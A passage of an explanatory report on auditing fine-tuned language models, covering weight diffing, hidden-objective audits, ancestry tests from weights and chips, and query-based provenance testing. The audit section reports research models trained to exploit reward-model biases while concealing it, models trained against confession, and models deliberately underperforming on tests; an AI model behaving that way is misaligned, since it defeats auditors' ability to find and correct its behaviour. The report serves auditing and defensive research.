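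Minder and colleagues stress that these were easy targets. They suspect that each model, trained on thousands of documents about one theme, overfitted by keeping that theme active all the time. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their own training data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text, which fits that explanation. When they mixed in as much ordinary text as themed text, the agents' average score fell below the level for getting the broad aim right. General chat training left little or no trace.

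Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get further with mixed data, and they need only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. For each token v and context x they compute

Δ(v, x) = score from the fine-tuned model − score from the parent.

They take the first 30 positions of each of about 1,000 texts, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and find which tokens appear most often. The two models must share a tokeniser. The method found more relevant words than Minder's at every ratio of ordinary to themed text they tried, up to two to one. Some changes, however, appeared only with Spanish or mathematical text, so a hospital worried about Dutch medical answers should run the comparison on Dutch medical text.

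Diffing can also mislead. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods found shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption. Both did catch the harmful advice of a misaligned Qwen model. Other methods split activations into features and look for those that only one of the two models has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with this approach on ten narrowly trained models. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that some apparent differences come from the tool that extracts the features. In a toy example with known answers, one such pattern appeared when the tool had 1,024 slots for 700 features and disappeared when it had 4,096 slots for 450.

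Training data would help an auditor identify which features came from fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method by Bricken and colleagues that fits the feature-extracting tool in steps, changing the model and the data separately. Only features that appear when the fine-tuned model processes its own fine-tuning data are likely to come from the fine-tuning. The auditor therefore needs the parent model, the derivative and the fine-tuning dataset. For firm 2's stage, the hospital can't be certain it has any of them.

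### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe 52 falsehoods about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and to exploit those preferences while hiding that it did so. They then gave teams of researchers a blind test. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report, and some of the teams spent tens of hours on it. Taylor and colleagues had auditors try to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors classified only one model in five correctly, and query access was not enough to find them.

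The 56 models in *AuditBench* allow a more systematic comparison. The investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success.

| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

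Tools that read the model's activations did worse than the best of these. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with plain chat, partly because it pursued false leads from noisy results.

This seems to contradict Minder's result, where reading activations more than doubled the success rate. The most likely explanation is that the tools in *AuditBench* examined only the suspect model, while Minder's agent had the difference between the suspect model and its parent. The two studies also used different agents and scoring methods, and the models in *AuditBench* were trained to conceal their behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kocher and colleagues add some support for this explanation by comparing a public copy of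 the Marks model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, with its parent. The model had been trained to hide its 52 false beliefs, yet one pass over ordinary web text turned up words linked to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

The odds of finding a behaviour also depend on how the model learned it and how strongly the model was trained not to confess it. In *AuditBench*, average success was 51.3 per cent for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent for models that learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession. The hospital does not know which kind of training firm 2 used, so it cannot tell how much a failed search should reassure it.

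### Stages that add up to the same total

Diffing two checkpoints shows the combined effect of everything done between them, but not how much each stage contributed. For example, suppose a base model has only two weights, (5, 3). Stage 1 changes them by (2, 1) and stage 2 by (−2, 1). The final weights are (5, 5), and the diff shows only the total change, (0, 2).

Someone with the base and final models can compute only the total change, (0, 2). The first stage could have been (0, 2) and the second (0, 0), or the stages could have been (−7, 10) and (7, −8). For any numbers a and b, stages of (a, b) and (−a, 2 − b) give the same total.

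Suppose, unrealistically, that the first weight controls refusals and the second controls Dutch. Then stage 1 taught the model to refuse and slightly improved its Dutch, and stage 2 removed the refusals and improved the Dutch again. The total change is better Dutch and no difference in refusals. Subtracting the intermediate checkpoint, (7, 4), from the final weights would reveal stage 2's change, (−2, 1).

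Without the base weights, even the total change is unknown. Weights of (5, 5) could come from adding (0, 2) to (5, 3) or (4, −1) to (1, 6). Subtracting the wrong base gives a specific but incorrect total, as may have happened with the two Llama models above.

Training a model with n weights in k stages produces kn unknown changes, but only the n total changes, one per weight, are known, which leaves (k − 1)n numbers free. For a model with 27 billion weights and three training stages, that is 54 billion.

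An investigator could dismiss many splits as unlikely because fine-tuning seldom moves weights far. Adapters limit the changes further. If two firms each merged in an adapter of inner dimension 16, their combined change to a weight matrix has rank at most 32, which full fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce. But one firm with an adapter of dimension 32 could have produced the same change, and even if the investigator knew there were two adapters, many different pairs would add up to it.

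Sorting the changes by subject does not separate the stages either. Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments and grouped the words it favoured by how often they rose together. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third contained fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. The method recovered the subjects but did not show whether one firm had trained the model on both or two firms had trained it on one each.

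### What the hospital could learn about firm 2

The hospital has θ4, the rounded file from its host. What it can learn about firm 2 depends on which earlier files it can get.

| Earlier files | Training it could isolate | What it could learn about firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing beyond how the finished assistant behaves |
| θ0, the base | Firms 1, 2 and 3 together | Perhaps that the model cards do not explain every change |
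| θ1, from firm 1 | Firms 2 and 3 together | Perhaps that something happened that firm 3's card does not explain |
| θ1 and θ2, firm 3's starting file | Firm 2 alone | The whole change that firm 2 made |

With θ0, the hospital could check whether the assistant was more or less safe than the base, but the base had no instruction tuning. Firm 1 may have added refusals that firm 2 then removed, as in the example with two weights.

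The file from firm 1 would be a much better starting point. If θ1 refused 95 per cent of a set of harmful requests and the assistant refused 70 per cent, the loss must have happened after firm 1's stage. The hospital would probably blame firm 3, the only later trainer it has heard of. Medical fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals, so the result would give the hospital no reason to suspect a missing firm.

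Diffing against θ1 might give a better hint, such as a rise in Dutch news vocabulary that firm 3's medical data does not explain. In one similar test, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, so the difference covered two kinds of training. Their agent identified the narrow final subject about as well as before. This is discouraging for the hospital because the late, narrow stage in its chain is firm 3's medical training. Medicine would probably dominate the comparison, and a broad Dutch stage before it might hardly show.

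The host's rounding makes small changes even harder to detect. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the host spaces 16 levels evenly across three standard deviations on either side of the mean, the typical rounding error is about 12 per cent of a typical weight. At the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, 17 of their 20 models, including larger ones, differed from the official model by less than 10 per cent. In a direct comparison of weights, the rounding error could therefore be larger than all the changes the three firms made. Rounding should have less effect on averages over thousands of texts, but the simplest solution is to ask the host for the original, unrounded file.

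Firm 3 could help most because it downloaded θ2, under firm 1's name, and may still have this missing checkpoint. If so, subtracting θ1 from it would give firm 2's change exactly, and the hospital could run safety tests and diffing on the two files without medical training obscuring the results. If firm 3 had deleted the file but kept D3 and its training settings, it could repeat its own stage from the real θ1. Because training is partly random, it would need several runs to measure how much the results vary. If θ3 differed from those runs by much more than they differed from each other, that would mean firm 3 had not started from firm 1's model.

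## Testing ancestry from a model's weights

Any comparison between the hospital's assistant and an earlier file depends on that file being an ancestor of the assistant. Researchers can check this without relying on model cards, because two models with a common ancestor share traces of the random numbers that ancestor's training started from.

### Why the random start survives

Most of a typical language model's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which each contain thousands of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies the layer's inputs by its own row of weights and passes on the result. The units are interchangeable before training, but their random initial weights might make unit 12 respond slightly more to digits and unit 4,000 slightly more to French. Training strengthens such differences. Real units rarely have such clear roles, but each unit's position in the list still depends on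 the random initial weights.

Fine-tuning gives the units no reason to trade places. If units 12 and 4,000 swapped all their weights, the model would give exactly the same answers, so the swap would not lower the loss. Fine-tuning also tends to move each weight only a little. Suppose it adds a change to a unit's row of weights that is c times as long as the row and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new rows, which is 1 for rows pointing the same way and 0 for rows at right angles, is then

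1/√(1 + c²).

A change 10 per cent as long as the original row leaves a similarity of 0.995, and a change three times as long as the row still leaves 0.32. Two unrelated random rows of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative.

The weights of unrelated models can be more similar than random rows would be. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.158 between two independently trained models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Official fine-tunes of four well-known base models had similarities above 0.9 to their bases. A tester therefore has to know how similar two unrelated models of the same kind would be.

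A model's random starting weights may even have a lasting effect on its behaviour. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes biases that exist in a model before any training and depend on its seed, the number used to initialise the random number generator. A later version of the paper reports that these biases still identified models after large-scale pre-training and further adaptation.

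### The permutation argument

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on the order of the hidden units. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that two models θa and θb began from independent random initialisations. The test treats only the starting weights as random and counts the data, its order and all other choices as part of a fixed training procedure. By this definition, two models trained on identical data from different random starts are independent.

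In most current language models, a feed-forward layer turns an input x into

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

Here G and U have one row for each hidden unit, D has one column for each, σ acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Reordering the rows of G and U and the columns of D in the same way doesn't change the layer's output.

The argument needs two assumptions about θa. The random starting weights z must be as likely to come up in one order as in any other. Training must also treat all units alike, so that reordering the units before training has the same effect as reordering them afterwards:

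A(Pz) = P·A(z),

where A is the training procedure and P a reordering. Standard training methods satisfy this. A method that gave unit 1 a faster learning rate than unit 2 would not.

Under these assumptions, a reordered copy of θa is exactly the model its developer would have got from an equally likely set of starting numbers. The tester can make T such copies by shuffling, with no training at all, and measure how similar each one is to θb. If θb is independent of θa, the real θa has no special claim to be the most similar of the T + 1 versions. It comes first with probability 1/(T + 1). When k copies are at least as similar to θb as the original, the p-value is

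p = (1 + k)/(T + 1).

This is the probability that an unrelated θa would rank at least this high by chance. Exact ties need a random tie-break. With 99 copies, a θa that ranks above all of them gets p = 0.01, and one that ranks below 30 of them gets p = 0.31.

The p-value cannot fall below 1/(T + 1), however closely the two models are related. To reach a p-value of one in a million, a tester would need 999,999 copies and would have to compare each with θb.

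The test's limit on false positives holds however θb was produced, so a developer can test a suspected copy without trusting its supplier. If the supplier did something unusual to θb, the test may miss a real relationship, but unrelated models will still get small p-values only as often as chance allows.

### A faster test by matching units

To avoid the floor, Zhu and colleagues match the units instead of making copies. For a given layer, they compute the cosine similarity between every unit in θa and every unit in θb, then pair the units one to one to maximize total similarity. If the models share an ancestor, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are independent, every pairing is equally likely.

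The Spearman correlation r measures how close the pairing is to the original order. With h units, and d the difference between a unit's position and that of its partner,

r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)) and t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)).

Comparing t with Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom gives the p-value.

For example, suppose a layer has five units, which pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Only the last two are out of place, each by one position, so Σd² = 2. Then r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, t is about 3.58, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02.

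The t-distribution is a rough approximation with so few units. Five units have 120 possible orders, and five of those are at least this close to the original, so the exact probability is 0.042. The test has far more power on real layers because they are much larger. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward layer.

A tester can shuffle each layer separately without affecting the others, so for unrelated models the layers give independent p-values. Zhu and colleagues combine them using Fisher's method, which compares −2Σln p with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. If all 32 layers of a model gave the p-value of 0.02 from the toy example, the combined p-value would be about 10⁻²³.

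### Results on models with known ancestry

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Six were trained from scratch, and the rest descended from those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B? | p-value from 99 copies | p-value from matching weights |
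|---|---|---|---|
| The first Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | At most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | At most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | At most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The lowest possible value with 99 copies is 0.01, and 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ is about the smallest number that the software could store at full precision. A model's name is a poor guide to its ancestry, since only version 1.5 of the two Vicuna versions descends from Llama 2.

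Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case in the table. Its developers started from CodeLlama, which Meta had made from Llama 2. Those two steps together added 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 originally received. Firms 1 to 3 probably used far less on the hospital's assistant, so the amount of training alone should not hide its ancestry.

Simpler comparisons did less well than the permutation test. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models, the first Llama and Amber, did. Earlier researchers had also found the plain distance between two models' weights unreliable, because related pairs are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. The permutation test uses the same distance successfully, probably because comparing a model with its own shuffled copies corrects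 for the overall size of its weights.

Similar training did not produce false positives. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. Over 18 billion tokens of training, the matching tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82. This is a short run by commercial standards, but the mathematical guarantee also covers longer ones.

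Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a model that had leaked from Mistral AI, against Llama 2 70B. The p-value was again as small as the software could store, while two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave 0.57 and 0.54. They conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The test shows only that the two models are related, but Meta had published Llama 2 several months before Miqu leaked, so there is little doubt that Llama 2 came first.

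The same kind of evidence could settle whether Rakuten AI 3.0 is related to DeepSeek V3. Both companies have published their models' weights, so anyone with enough computer memory could compare them.

### Reordered units and the robust test

The exact test matches units by position, so a supplier who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could shuffle them. The model would give the same answers as before, but its units would no longer be in the same order as the base model's. For the four official fine-tunes in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffling removed more than 93 per cent of the measured similarity to the base.

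A supplier might also do this for a good reason. Tan and colleagues' defence against inherited jailbreaks secretly rearranges and rescales the base's weights before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned this way would probably fail the exact test, even if the firm openly named the base.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Each hidden unit has a row in G and a row in U, and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both rows together or the model's answers will change. The tester runs ordinary text through both models and matches their units twice, once using G's outputs and once using U's. The tester then computes the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. The matchings should agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are unrelated.

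Suppose a supplier had shuffled the five units of the toy example, so that they now pair with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The correlation with the original order, r, is 0.3, with p about 0.31, so the model would look unrelated. But if both matchings give 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation between them is 1.

This robust test no longer gives an exact p-value. It rests on a conjecture that no change can separate the two rows of a unit without altering the model's output, which is unproven because nobody can list every possible disguise. The evidence is still good. The results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs, as real p-values would be, and were practically zero for all related pairs. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layers of Vicuna 1.5, one at a time, with layers twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still linked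 every replacement layer to Llama 2.

The robust test also works on models of different shapes and can show which of their parts are related. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning some of the weights from Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. Within the first of these blocks, the 8,192 surviving hidden units came from all over the original 14,336. Such a test would help with a model assembled from parts, for which a single yes or no would be misleading.

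*Training Leaves Traces* avoids the matching step altogether by multiplying the matrices on either side of the hidden units. For a reordering P,

(DPᵀ)(PU) = DU,

so the order drops out of the product. Its score for the four fine-tunes changed by less than one part in ten million when the units were shuffled. Neither method has faced a determined opponent who knew how it worked and could retrain the whole model.

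### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, including tools for AI systems, released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program for testing ancestry. The program first compares two models' configurations. If these don't show whether the models are related, it computes five measures from the weights. One compares the weights directly. Two use the embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent each token, with one comparing the relationships between them and the other their lengths. The other two compare the small layers that rescale activations and how the size of the weights varies with depth. The program combines the five into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a match. It ignores tokeniser similarity, because developers often reuse a tokeniser for an unrelated model.

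Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, including quantised models, merged adapters and independent reproductions of well-known designs. The company reports that the kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised derivative. This result is encouraging for the hospital, which has only the 4-bit file from its host.

The kit misclassified four of the 111 pairs. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. But Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1 per cent and a recall of 94.6 per cent, which works out to three related pairs that the kit missed and one unrelated pair that it matched. Cisco's explanation fits the misses better than the false match.

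The kit's search mode compares a model with about 150 known base models, so a rate of one false match in 56 would produce two or three false matches per search. The real rate is probably lower, since Cisco chose its unrelated pairs to be difficult. Still, the score is not a probability, and a hospital that got a score of 0.74 for some base would want to confirm the match with Zhu's test. That test gives a p-value, and one as small as 10⁻³⁰⁸ would still be overwhelming evidence after correcting for 150 comparisons.

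Results from the configuration stage need even more caution. Cisco says that identical specifications allow a confident verdict that two models are related, but also that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. The weight scores are the more reliable part of the output.

### Nemotron and Qwen

In August 2026 Cisco and VAIL, a company with its own fingerprinting method, published *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The researchers chose this family because its members have different documented ancestors. Nvidia built some on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights.

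The researchers found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in a catalogue of models and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's version compared weights and took the 15 nearest neighbours from 184 models. VAIL's version compared the probabilities that models produce for fixed inputs and took the 100 nearest neighbours from 1,159 models.

| Documented base | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by outputs |
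|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To check that this was not luck, Chang and colleagues shuffled the shares among the groups 100,000 times. No shuffled version of Cisco's data fitted the order as well as the real data did, so the p-value is 0.00001, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. This may be too low, because many Nemotron models are close variants of one another and so are not independent evidence.

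The models that Nvidia trained from its own weights had an average number of Qwen neighbours when compared by weights, but more than average when compared by outputs. Training on text written by Qwen could cause this, and Nvidia does use such text. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but cannot rule out that the result comes from differences between the two catalogues or methods.

This study is much weaker than Zhu's as a test of any single model. When models were compared by weights, Qwen models made up 7 to 33 per cent of a model's neighbours, whether it was built on Qwen or on Nvidia's own weights. A Nemotron model with three Qwen neighbours out of 15 could therefore belong to either group. The study took every model's ancestry from Nvidia's own documents, so it confirms that known ancestry leaves a trace under a new publisher's name, but it did not uncover any ancestry that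 Nvidia had left out. Both companies benefit if customers decide they need such tools, though the published limitations are frank.

Chang and colleagues argue against rules that sort models by the publisher's country. A model with an American label was still linked to Qwen, and a Chinese publisher may have no access to a model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

### Traces of the chips used at the start

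In November 2026 an American research group, Unemployment Labs, claimed to have also used models' initial weights to identify the type of chip that generated them. Its founder, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined six models by four Chinese companies: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. According to The Vanguard, all six match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence for export to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek had disclosed the chips used for V3 but not those used for V4. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models it analysed.

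The method relies on how PyTorch, the usual software for training models, produces random starting weights. A seed determines the random numbers, and many parallel workers put them in place. In DePue's simplified example, given in Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists 132 processing units for Nvidia's older Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for the two Blackwell groups.

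Training changes most of these numbers but can leave a few unchanged, such as those in the rows for tokens that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values. A search that large will produce some good matches by accident. He estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, while the strongest results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

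He then ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the work, 16 more rows were closely correlated and training had partly altered the other 8. A Hopper H100 could not reproduce these rows, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. Kimi K3 had only 13 preserved rows available, and a rented GB200 matched them all. DePue also checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* quotes the report as claiming agreement in every case.

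The main alternative explanation is an AMD MI300X chip with about half of its units switched off. DePue confirmed that this setup can produce the same layout. He ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because the exact values differ, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

A match identifies the chip that generated the starting weights, but a developer could move a model to other hardware before training it. The report, as quoted by The Vanguard, therefore says the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". A match also cannot show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke export rules. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies can currently rent such chips abroad legally. The report opens with a stronger claim, quoted by Claburn in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite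 export controls*, that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models". Estimates that some of the models needed thousands of Blackwell chips are weaker still, and the report expresses little confidence in them.

Outside checks remain limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he does not name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, says that the public code lacked data for V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. If the reported figures are right, the exact match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is hard to dismiss. The results for the other five models deserve more caution until someone repeats the tests.

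Initial values can also reveal some of a model's later history. According to Financial Express, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has weights from the Hopper era, except for one small part that matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later. If fine-tuning didn't change the unused rows, a derivative would contain them too, and finding them in another company's model would be strong evidence of shared ancestry. Rounding to 4 bits would make such rows less precise, which is another reason for the hospital to ask its host for the original file.

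### What a match leaves open

Suppose the hospital gets firm 3's unrounded θ3, compares it with firm 1's θ1 and finds a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸. This is strong evidence that the two models are related, but it doesn't confirm the claim in firm 3's model card that firm 1's model is the base. Both models descend from θ0, so the result would be the same if firm 3 had started from θ0 and never touched firm 1's model, or if firm 1 had built on firm 3's work. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. Release dates can help show which model came first, as they did for Miqu, though a supplier can publish an old model late.

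Firm 2's stage would not affect the result either. Llemma matches Llama 2 even if the tester has never heard of CodeLlama, the model that came between them. Later training hardly weakens the result, which is the test's great strength but also means it cannot be used to count the stages. A match also doesn't show what data any of the firms used or who gave the file to whom.

A shared random start does not quite prove copying. Two teams that train models of the same shape with the same software, chip and seed could start from identical weights without seeing each other's work. This is conceivable because programmers often choose the same few seeds, and DePue found one seed in both DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash. But two companies would have to match on every detail that affects the starting weights, so this is very unlikely for large commercial models.

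These tests do not detect distillation, so the assistant would count as independent of any commercial model that had generated its training data. The exception is a student that starts from some of its teacher's weights. This is most likely why DistilGPT2, a small model distilled from GPT-2, tests as clearly related to it. Chang and colleagues define provenance more broadly, to include formal distillation, so under their definition a model could be linked to a teacher that Zhu's test correctly classifies as independent.

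Zhu's tests and Cisco's kit work only on models whose weights the tester can read. The hospital could run them if its host gave it the weights file, but a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted product has just the answers to compare.

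## Testing ancestry by querying a model

If the hospital rented its assistant as a hosted service, it could still send prompts to the assistant and compare the answers with those of a public model that might be its base. Fine-tuning leaves many patterns in a model's answers unchanged, so close agreement may indicate shared ancestry. But unrelated models also agree to some extent, and it is hard to know how much.

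### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare models one token at a time. They give the suspect g and the candidate parent f the same unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and count how often both continue with the same token. Over T prompts, the similarity is

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree)/T.

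Each prompt must have several plausible continuations. Nearly every model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is little evidence of ancestry. The test also assumes that each model outputs its most probable token. If a service samples tokens instead, the tester can repeat each prompt and take the most frequent answer.

No fixed value of μ separates related models from unrelated ones, because heavy fine-tuning lowers it and similar training data raises it. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which have similar abilities to the candidate parent f but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. They conclude that f is the parent only if the suspect agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

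For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 540. The pooled rate is 0.58, and the usual z-test for two proportions gives

z = (0.62 − 0.54)/√(2 × 0.58 × 0.42/1,000) ≈ 3.6.

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur with probability about 0.00015. Testing against ten controls raises the chance of a false positive, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. This sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control has the largest p-value, and even that is below 0.05/10, so all ten comparisons pass.

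A tester with no particular parent in mind can start from a list of candidates. The tester finds which candidate or control agrees with the suspect most often, then compares that model with all the others. If the model is a control, the test ends with no parent identified.

### Results on over 600 models

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face, in two benchmarks. One has 100 derivatives of ten well-known models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other has 383 derivatives among models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the method's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real derivatives that it finds.

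| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall was 80 to 90 per cent. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches. A suspect might agree with one unrelated model 56 per cent of the time and with the next closest model 54 per cent of the time. That difference is real but has nothing to do with ancestry. If it is measured over 1,000 prompts, z is only 0.9, but over 5,000 prompts z reaches 2.0.

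More prompts could not have raised recall much further, because the true parent was the model that agreed most with the derivative for only 93 per cent of the larger derivatives and 89 per cent of the smaller ones. For the rest, another model agreed with the derivative at least as closely.

The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it dropped to 55 per cent on the larger models and below 10 per cent on the smaller ones, which include specialised medical and coding models. Two coding models will agree more than a coding model and a general one, so a tester whose controls include no coding models may mistake a shared speciality for shared ancestry.

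Testers can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the candidates and controls disagree with one another. Nikolić and colleagues reached similar accuracy with 500 such prompts instead of 3,000, though the statistical guarantee no longer applies because the prompts are not independent. The bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold for models with far more than 4 billion parameters. The benchmark's answer key is also imperfect because it relies on names, descriptions and similar weights for smaller models whose uploaders had not declared a base.

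### How rare derivatives lower precision

Precision depends on the mix of models as well as on the test. Let r be the recall, f the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly flags, and π the share of derivatives among the models tested. Then

precision = rπ/(rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a test has a recall of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and an investigator runs it on 1,000 models. If 200 of them are derivatives of the model in question, the test finds 170 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 800, so about 96 per cent of its matches are correct. If only 20 are derivatives, it finds 17 and wrongly flags about 10, so only about 63 per cent of its matches are correct, even though its recall and false-positive rate are the same.

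Derivatives were very common in the two benchmarks. Every suspect in the larger-model benchmark had a parent among the candidates, as did about 72 per cent of suspects in the other. Descendants of any one model would be much rarer in a search of a whole platform. Even Qwen's derivatives make up less than 6 per cent of the repositories on Hugging Face. At that rate, the test in the example would have a precision of about 84 per cent, and its precision would be lower for any smaller family.

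Nikolić and colleagues also tried naming a suspected parent in advance, which raised precision to almost 100 per cent. But half of the pairs in that experiment were genuine, and the false parents were chosen at random. In a real dispute, the accuser would probably name a model because it already seemed similar, and such a model is much harder to rule out than a random one.

### Unrelated models that resemble each other

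Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, object that independent models can agree more often than related ones. Their example comes from Pythia, a family of open research models. Its developers separately trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8 per cent of next tokens, while a fine-tune of the first model agreed with it on only 77.1 per cent.

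The closest of Nikolić's ten standard controls agreed with that model on 64.5 per cent, so the test would have wrongly classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Using more prompts would have lowered the p-value without correcting the error.

This example does not show how often such errors happen. Kuditipudi and colleagues used passages from the Pile as prompts, and these may bring out the effect of shared training data more strongly than Nikolić's short sentences. Adding another Pile-trained model to the controls would also have raised the baseline. But the tester has to know what the models were trained on to choose such a control, and suppliers seldom publish that. The choice is even harder when suppliers don't disclose which models generated their training data, since two models trained on the same commercial model's text may resemble each other for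 that reason alone.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that can distinguish descent from shared training data. Models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on, which the researchers call palimpsestic memorisation. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to passages the later they appeared in a particular training run, it probably descends from the model that run produced.

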